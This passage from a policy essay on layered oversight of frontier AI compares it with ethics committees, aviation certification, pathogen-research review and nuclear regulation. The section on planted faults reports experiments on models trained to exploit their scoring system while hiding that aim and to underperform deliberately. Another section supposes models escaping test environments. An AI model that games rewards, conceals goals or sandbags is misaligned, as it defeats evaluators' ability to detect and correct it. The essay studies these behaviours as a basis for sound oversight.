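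The most ambitious attempt in Congress was a draft bill of June 4, 2026. It came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would preempt state laws on the development of AI for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

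A federal AI bill would freeze state consumer protections for three years in return for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours of its release, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call quotes a safety group's complaint that the proposal did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

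Congress had not passed such a law by early December, so the state laws remained in force. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Whether preemption would make people safer depends on what replaces the state laws. Two audits a year would be more than Illinois requires, and a federal auditor might have easier access to classified evidence about cyberattacks or biological weapons. But if the federal rules were weak, nobody could add to them for three years. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027 and it covered the Illinois law, the first Illinois audits could not start until about 2030, when models will probably be far more capable.

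Congress has less drastic options. It could set a minimum standard and let states go further, which would allow them to keep experimenting but would leave rules that differ from state to state. Or it could copy the Clean Air Act, under which California can ask for permission to set stricter limits on car emissions and other states can adopt either the federal limits or California's. Manufacturers then face at most two sets of rules. This arrangement is politically vulnerable, as Congress showed in 2025 when it voted to cancel California's latest permissions. But it lasted for decades and let the whole country see whether stricter limits worked.

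For frontier AI, the best compromise might be a single federal system for reports and audits that shares the results with the states. It would remove most of the duplication that companies complain about. State officials could still read the evidence and warn the public if they thought the federal regulator had missed something.

### The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The UK has tried to coordinate its regulators without changing their powers. In 2020 the competition, data protection and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the financial regulator joined the following year. The forum has a small staff and publishes an annual plan, but each member makes its own decisions under the laws that apply to it.

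The forum is useful when several members have authority over the same product. Suppose a bank wants to use an AI agent to advise its customers. The financial regulator cares whether the advice is suitable, the data protection regulator cares whether the bank may use customers' records, and the competition regulator cares whether the agent steers customers unfairly toward the bank's own products. In 2024 the forum started a one-year pilot in which a company with such a question could get a single informal answer from all four members instead of asking each one separately. The answer did not bind any of the regulators.

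Members have also published joint statements about conflicts between their goals. More data sharing, for example, can help new companies compete but also threaten privacy. A joint statement is similar to a memorandum of understanding and has the same weakness, which is that each regulator can change its mind. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended establishing the forum in law and giving its members a duty to cooperate, but the government preferred to keep it voluntary.

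The forum can do little about the gaps in British oversight of frontier models, because its members can pool only the powers they already have. They could agree which of them should take the lead when an AI agent leaks bank customers' records, but none of them has the power to demand safety evidence before a company releases a model. The EU has avoided this problem by making its AI Office responsible for general-purpose models and leaving most uses to national authorities. If Parliament created a regulator for frontier AI, the forum would be a sensible place for it and the four existing members to agree who handles a model and who handles the products built on it.

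## How to tell whether a layered arrangement works

A new frontier AI regulator could agree on a sensible division of work with the four existing regulators and still let dangerous models through. To find out whether a layered arrangement works, someone has to decide in advance what would count as success, then collect evidence that could reveal failure.

### Six things to measure

| Measure | How to estimate it | How it can mislead |
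|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases missed | Plant known faults, or recheck a random sample of approvals | Reviewers with the same blind spot confirm one another's mistakes |
| Safe cases blocked | Follow up refusals, for example when a rival releases a similar model | Nobody sees what a blocked model would have done |
| Delay | Count the days from first preparing an application to the decision | The official review period may be a small part of the wait |
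| Cost | Add up staff time and fees for the company and every reviewer | Work that moves to another office can look like a saving |
| Decisions changed by review | Compare the company's original plan with what it finally did | A company may fix problems beforehand because it expects a review |
| Acceptance by the losing side | Track appeals and compliance, and survey the people who lost | A company that nearly always wins has little to complain about |

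Judging whether an arrangement works requires counting both the dangerous models it approves and the safe ones it refuses, because a regulator that refused every model would never approve a dangerous one. Mistaken refusals are harder to notice, since the people who would have benefited from a safe model may never know, whereas the victims of a dangerous one will probably find out. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refuse too often, unless someone deliberately looks for mistaken refusals.

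Acceptance matters because a company that considers a refusal illegitimate will look for a way around it, and residents who distrust an approval will fight the next one. People can accept a decision they disagree with, so evaluators could survey the losing side on whether they had a fair chance to make their case and whether they understand the reasons.

### Why a quiet record proves little

Whether disasters happen is a weak test of a layered arrangement when the harms are rare. Suppose each release has the same probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n releases without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with such a run, is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

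After 30 releases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 10%. The same rule limited what 1,000 clean test runs could show about an AI agent, but releases are much rarer than test runs, and lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failure-free releases.

A record without disasters is weak evidence that an arrangement is good rather than mediocre. If 1% of releases cause a disaster, there is a 74% chance that 30 in a row will cause none. If 5% do, the chance is still 21%. Real releases provide even less evidence, because the early models may have been harmless only because they couldn't do much. Limited capability was METR's main reason for considering Anthropic's models low-risk.

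Near misses are more common than serious harm, so officials can learn from them sooner. Suppose one in 50 escapes from a test environment does serious harm, and better oversight cuts escapes from 40 a year to 10. Officials would easily notice the fall in escapes. But the chance of a year without serious harm would only have risen from about 45% to 82%, so a year's harm figures alone would be little evidence of the improvement. However, the count of near misses also rises when companies get better at noticing and reporting them.

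### Twelve committees and one protocol

Another way to test reviewers is to give several of them the same case. Research ethics committees decide whether a study on people may go ahead. In the UK, a trial at many hospitals needs approval from only one committee, so normally nobody learns what another would have decided. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same application to 12 committees whose members didn't know about the experiment.

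The trial was real and compared two common practices for premature babies during blood transfusions, stopping their milk feeds and continuing them. Staff would explain the trial to the parents and enroll each baby unless the parents opted out. The researchers gave every committee standardized answers to its questions. Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it, all because of the opt-out, which one called "recruitment without consent".

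Two of these committees picked at random would have reached opposite decisions 41% of the time (27 of the 66 possible pairs). A refused applicant therefore had a good chance of success elsewhere, and Gale and colleagues advise researchers with a well-defended proposal to resubmit it to another committee. Resubmitting is forum shopping, though it is reasonable if the refusal was a mistake.

The experiment measured inconsistency, not error. No committee objected to collecting the trial's data from electronic patient records, but 12 committees can agree and still be wrong. The committees split over values, so more scientific training would probably not have resolved the disagreement, whereas a published rule on opt-out consent might have. The result may not apply to every committee or every kind of study, since 61 of the 88 invited committees declined to take part and the experiment used only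 one trial.

A regulator could cheaply run a similar experiment in AI by sending one safety case, with the company's name removed, to three panels that don't confer. If the panels disagreed about whether the evidence met the standard, the regulator would find out that its standard was too vague before a company exploited it.

### The American move to a single board

American hospitals used to have their own ethics boards review the same study. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one study through 14 boards. Twelve used a faster procedure and two held a full meeting, and 11 of the 14 sites had to document participants' consent. Approval took 14 days on average, but local researchers had taken 45 days to submit their applications, possibly because they found the rules unclear. Measuring only the boards' review time would have missed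 most of the delay.

In January 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, began requiring each multisite trial to use a single institutional review board (IRB, the American name for an ethics committee). According to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, a similar change to the wider federal rules was due to take effect two years later.

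Shared review boards have had mixed results. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a case study of a children's medical device in which a shared board took 11 months to approve the first hospital and about a month to approve each later one. It also cites a study in which shared boards decided on industry trials in a fifth of the time local boards took. But *ACTIV trials*, on research into COVID-19 treatments, reports that many hospitals kept extra local reviews even though using a single board was compulsory.

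*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* concludes that many of the expected benefits have not arrived, and that many investigators and review offices feel the change has shifted their work or increased it. The change was made nationwide, but the paper adds that the resources and systems needed to test whether studies now start sooner are not yet in place.

Speed alone would not show that single IRB review works, and *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* objects to judging it only on efficiency. Nobody seems to have measured well whether one board protects participants as well as several did. Removing duplicate reviews could weaken protection by removing a backup. It could also strengthen protection, since duplicate reviews can make studies less likely to meet ethical standards, according to findings cited in *The IRB Reliance Exchange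 (IREx)*.

Single review also makes each board's mistakes more consequential. PharmTech (2023), a trade publication, reports that a small number of boards now review nearly half of American research on investigational products, up from a quarter in 2012. It also reports that one of the two federal agencies overseeing these boards makes only three or four routine inspections a year. A country that chose a single reviewer for frontier AI should expect to spend some of the savings on checking that reviewer.

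### Lost information and the Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators can learn from a single disaster by tracing who knew what beforehand. Boeing's 737 MAX flew passengers for 17 months without a fatal accident. Then one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

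The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Delegation saved the FAA from hiring thousands more engineers, and flying in the US had become extremely safe under the system. A committee of the US House of Representatives, the Transportation Department's inspector general and a panel of aviation authorities from several countries examined what had gone wrong.

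Investigators found that important facts about MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, had failed to reach the people who needed them. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speed and to move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speed. FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not. Those officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

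Boeing also had a warning from a 2012 simulator session, when a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House committee found that some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the session, but found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

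After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. The FAA already had a reasonable estimate of the danger, so the problem was more a bad decision about acceptable risk than a failure to pass on information.

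An inquiry like this is good at finding where a system broke, but it starts from a case that went wrong. It can't show how often delegation loses information without a crash, or whether FAA engineers would have noticed the problem if they had done all the work themselves. The House committee did find one measure that had been available earlier, a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An AI regulator could run the same survey anonymously every year among company safety staff and embedded evaluators.

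A company might give an agent new tools, or permission to act without asking, after an evaluator has finished testing it. To catch such changes, the regulator could also compare each release with the version each reviewer saw, and ask the company to explain any important difference.

### Reviewing the reviewers of pathogen research

Some scientists alter viruses in ways that could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, partly to learn which natural changes to watch for. From 2017, American funding agencies had to refer the riskiest proposals to a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The panel reviewed only four projects before 2025, according to HHS (ASPR, *Research Reviews*). It accepted two with changes and found the risky parts of the other two unacceptable as proposed.

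The panel therefore changed every project it reviewed, which would be a perfect score for decisions changed by review, but it reviewed only the projects that agencies sent. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, examined the system. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes the GAO's conclusion that the referral rule allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", so HHS could not be sure it was reviewing everything it should. If the agencies had referred only a fifth of the dangerous proposals, even a flawless panel would have missed the other 80%.

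Outsiders couldn't work out the real fraction, because GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS told other federal bodies, but not the public, how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens. GAO had asked HHS in 2023 to standardize its terms and publish more about its reviews, and HHS had done neither by December 2025. The benefits were also hard to judge, because experts disagreed about how far this research had directly led to vaccines or treatments.

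President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025, and NIH suspended funding for the affected projects the following month. By September the administration had missed its deadlines for the new rules, as Reason (2025) reported. It published them the following July in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous work, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, when the results could seriously harm society. Proposals that might fall into those categories go to a single independent body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable and must publish an annual report.

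The most useful change for measurement is that this body may audit, at random, up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work was not of this kind. If 20 of 1,000 such declarations were wrong, an audit of 250 would find about five on average, and officials could multiply the number found by four to estimate the total. If only four were wrong, the audit would miss all of them about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The method works only if the auditors recognize wrong declarations. The policy also permits the audits without requiring them.

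Most attention goes to AI models that a company says have crossed a danger threshold. A regulator could also recheck a random sample of the models the company says are below it, to estimate how many the company misjudged.

Scientists are worried about the opposite mistake, which is restricting too much research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a microbiologists' society that expects the new bans to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. 虎嗅网's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, who thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. It is too early to know which, because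 the agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy.

### Scoring 24 countries

Comparing countries may offer more evidence than studying one system at a time. The most detailed attempt for frontier AI is the November 2026 assessment by Qiao and colleagues. The assessment is based on 130 yes-or-no questions about public evidence up to the end of August, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute or requires companies to report incidents. The answers place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, with no overall score or rank. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, compared with about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy AI.

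Qiao and colleagues place a country in either of the top two tiers for deployment control only if it has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system at least once since 2024. This is better than counting laws, but it doesn't show whether the intervention was wise. The June order against Anthropic's models would appear to count, although the public has never seen the evidence behind it. The test would also give a lower score to a country that had no reason to intervene.

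A government could also improve its results by opening an institute and publishing a few reports, even if nobody read them. The same limitation applies to the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarizes the index's finding that laws and strategies are spreading faster than the means of enforcing them. This finding is useful, but it describes what governments have built and doesn't show how much harm they have prevented.

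Adding incident figures to such a comparison wouldn't solve the problem. Rich countries had stronger arrangements on average, but some of them also have more AI developers and better reporting, so oversight might appear to cause incidents on a simple chart. The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat avoided this by randomly choosing which factories got the new rules. There are too few frontier companies to randomize by company, but a regulator could randomly choose which of a company's model updates get a deeper outside review, then compare how many serious faults turn up later in each group.

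### Planted faults and exercises

Most of these methods are limited because no one knows the right answer in advance. Planting a fault avoids this problem, because the tester knows what the checkers should find. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Years without a successful attack had given no sign that screeners would miss so many.

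AI researchers have started doing this too. In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which it trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams tried to discover the hidden aim. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is some of the best direct evidence that an evaluator's level of access matters, although it comes from one model and four teams.

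In December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise in which one team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform deliberately in certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. If the same is true of frontier models, a good safety record on capability tests deserves less trust than companies and governments give it.

The 3/n rule also applies to planted faults. An evaluator that finds 30 out of 30 has shown only that it probably misses fewer than about 10% of faults like those. But a regulator can plant 30 faults in a few weeks, whereas 30 major releases might take years. The main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than ones nobody has imagined.

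Exercises test whether the bodies can act together. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency ran a simulated AI security incident with companies and other agencies, and later published a guide to sharing information. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the countries they assessed had stable cross-border arrangements for exchanging risk information and holding joint exercises. They suggest learning from public health, where the World Health Organization ran a multinational outbreak simulation in April 2026.

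The published AI experiments have mostly tested evaluators, so they don't show what happens after an evaluator reports a problem. A fuller exercise would give AISI a model with a planted flaw and measure how long it took someone with legal power to make a decision. Although OpenAI can halt a training job within seconds, the job would keep running for three weeks if the order took that long.

### What carries over from nuclear power

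People who design AI oversight often borrow from nuclear power and weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that did so. Those on domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic. They recommended, for example, that developers be required to show that a risk is below a set level, that regulators have deep technical expertise, and that companies decide in advance which events to report. None of these measures depends on nuclear physics, so they could plausibly work for AI.

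International nuclear controls are harder to copy for AI. Inspectors can count and measure nuclear material, but software is easy to duplicate and hard to detect, and there is no close nuclear equivalent to a model whose weights anyone can download. Some of the works therefore propose tracking advanced chips. AI also changes faster, private companies lead its development, and governments don't share the alarm that followed Hiroshima.

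Hatz argues that the comparison is valuable despite these differences because it gives people a vocabulary for rivalry between states, easier ways to discuss ambitious proposals, and warnings about mistakes. One warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one of the works, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A similar AI plan that locked in one country's lead would probably fail for the same reason.

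These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they are not evidence that a nuclear-style arrangement would make AI safe. Hatz reviewed only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear field, so her review mostly leaves out people who found nothing to learn there. She also notes that we can't tell from history what would have happened under different rules.

The largest difference between regulating AI and regulating nuclear power or aviation may be how much experience regulators can accumulate. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and a single design can operate for decades, so its record helps predict how it will perform next year. Aviation regulators have even more experience to draw on, with tens of millions of flights a year. But a frontier model may have a successor within months, and a good record for the old model is weak evidence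 about a more capable one.

Pathogen research is a closer match for frontier AI. It involves few cases, possible harm on an enormous scale, results too dangerous to publish in full, and experts who disagree about the benefits. It has had government oversight for much longer, yet GAO could not establish that the riskiest proposals were reaching the panel meant to review them.
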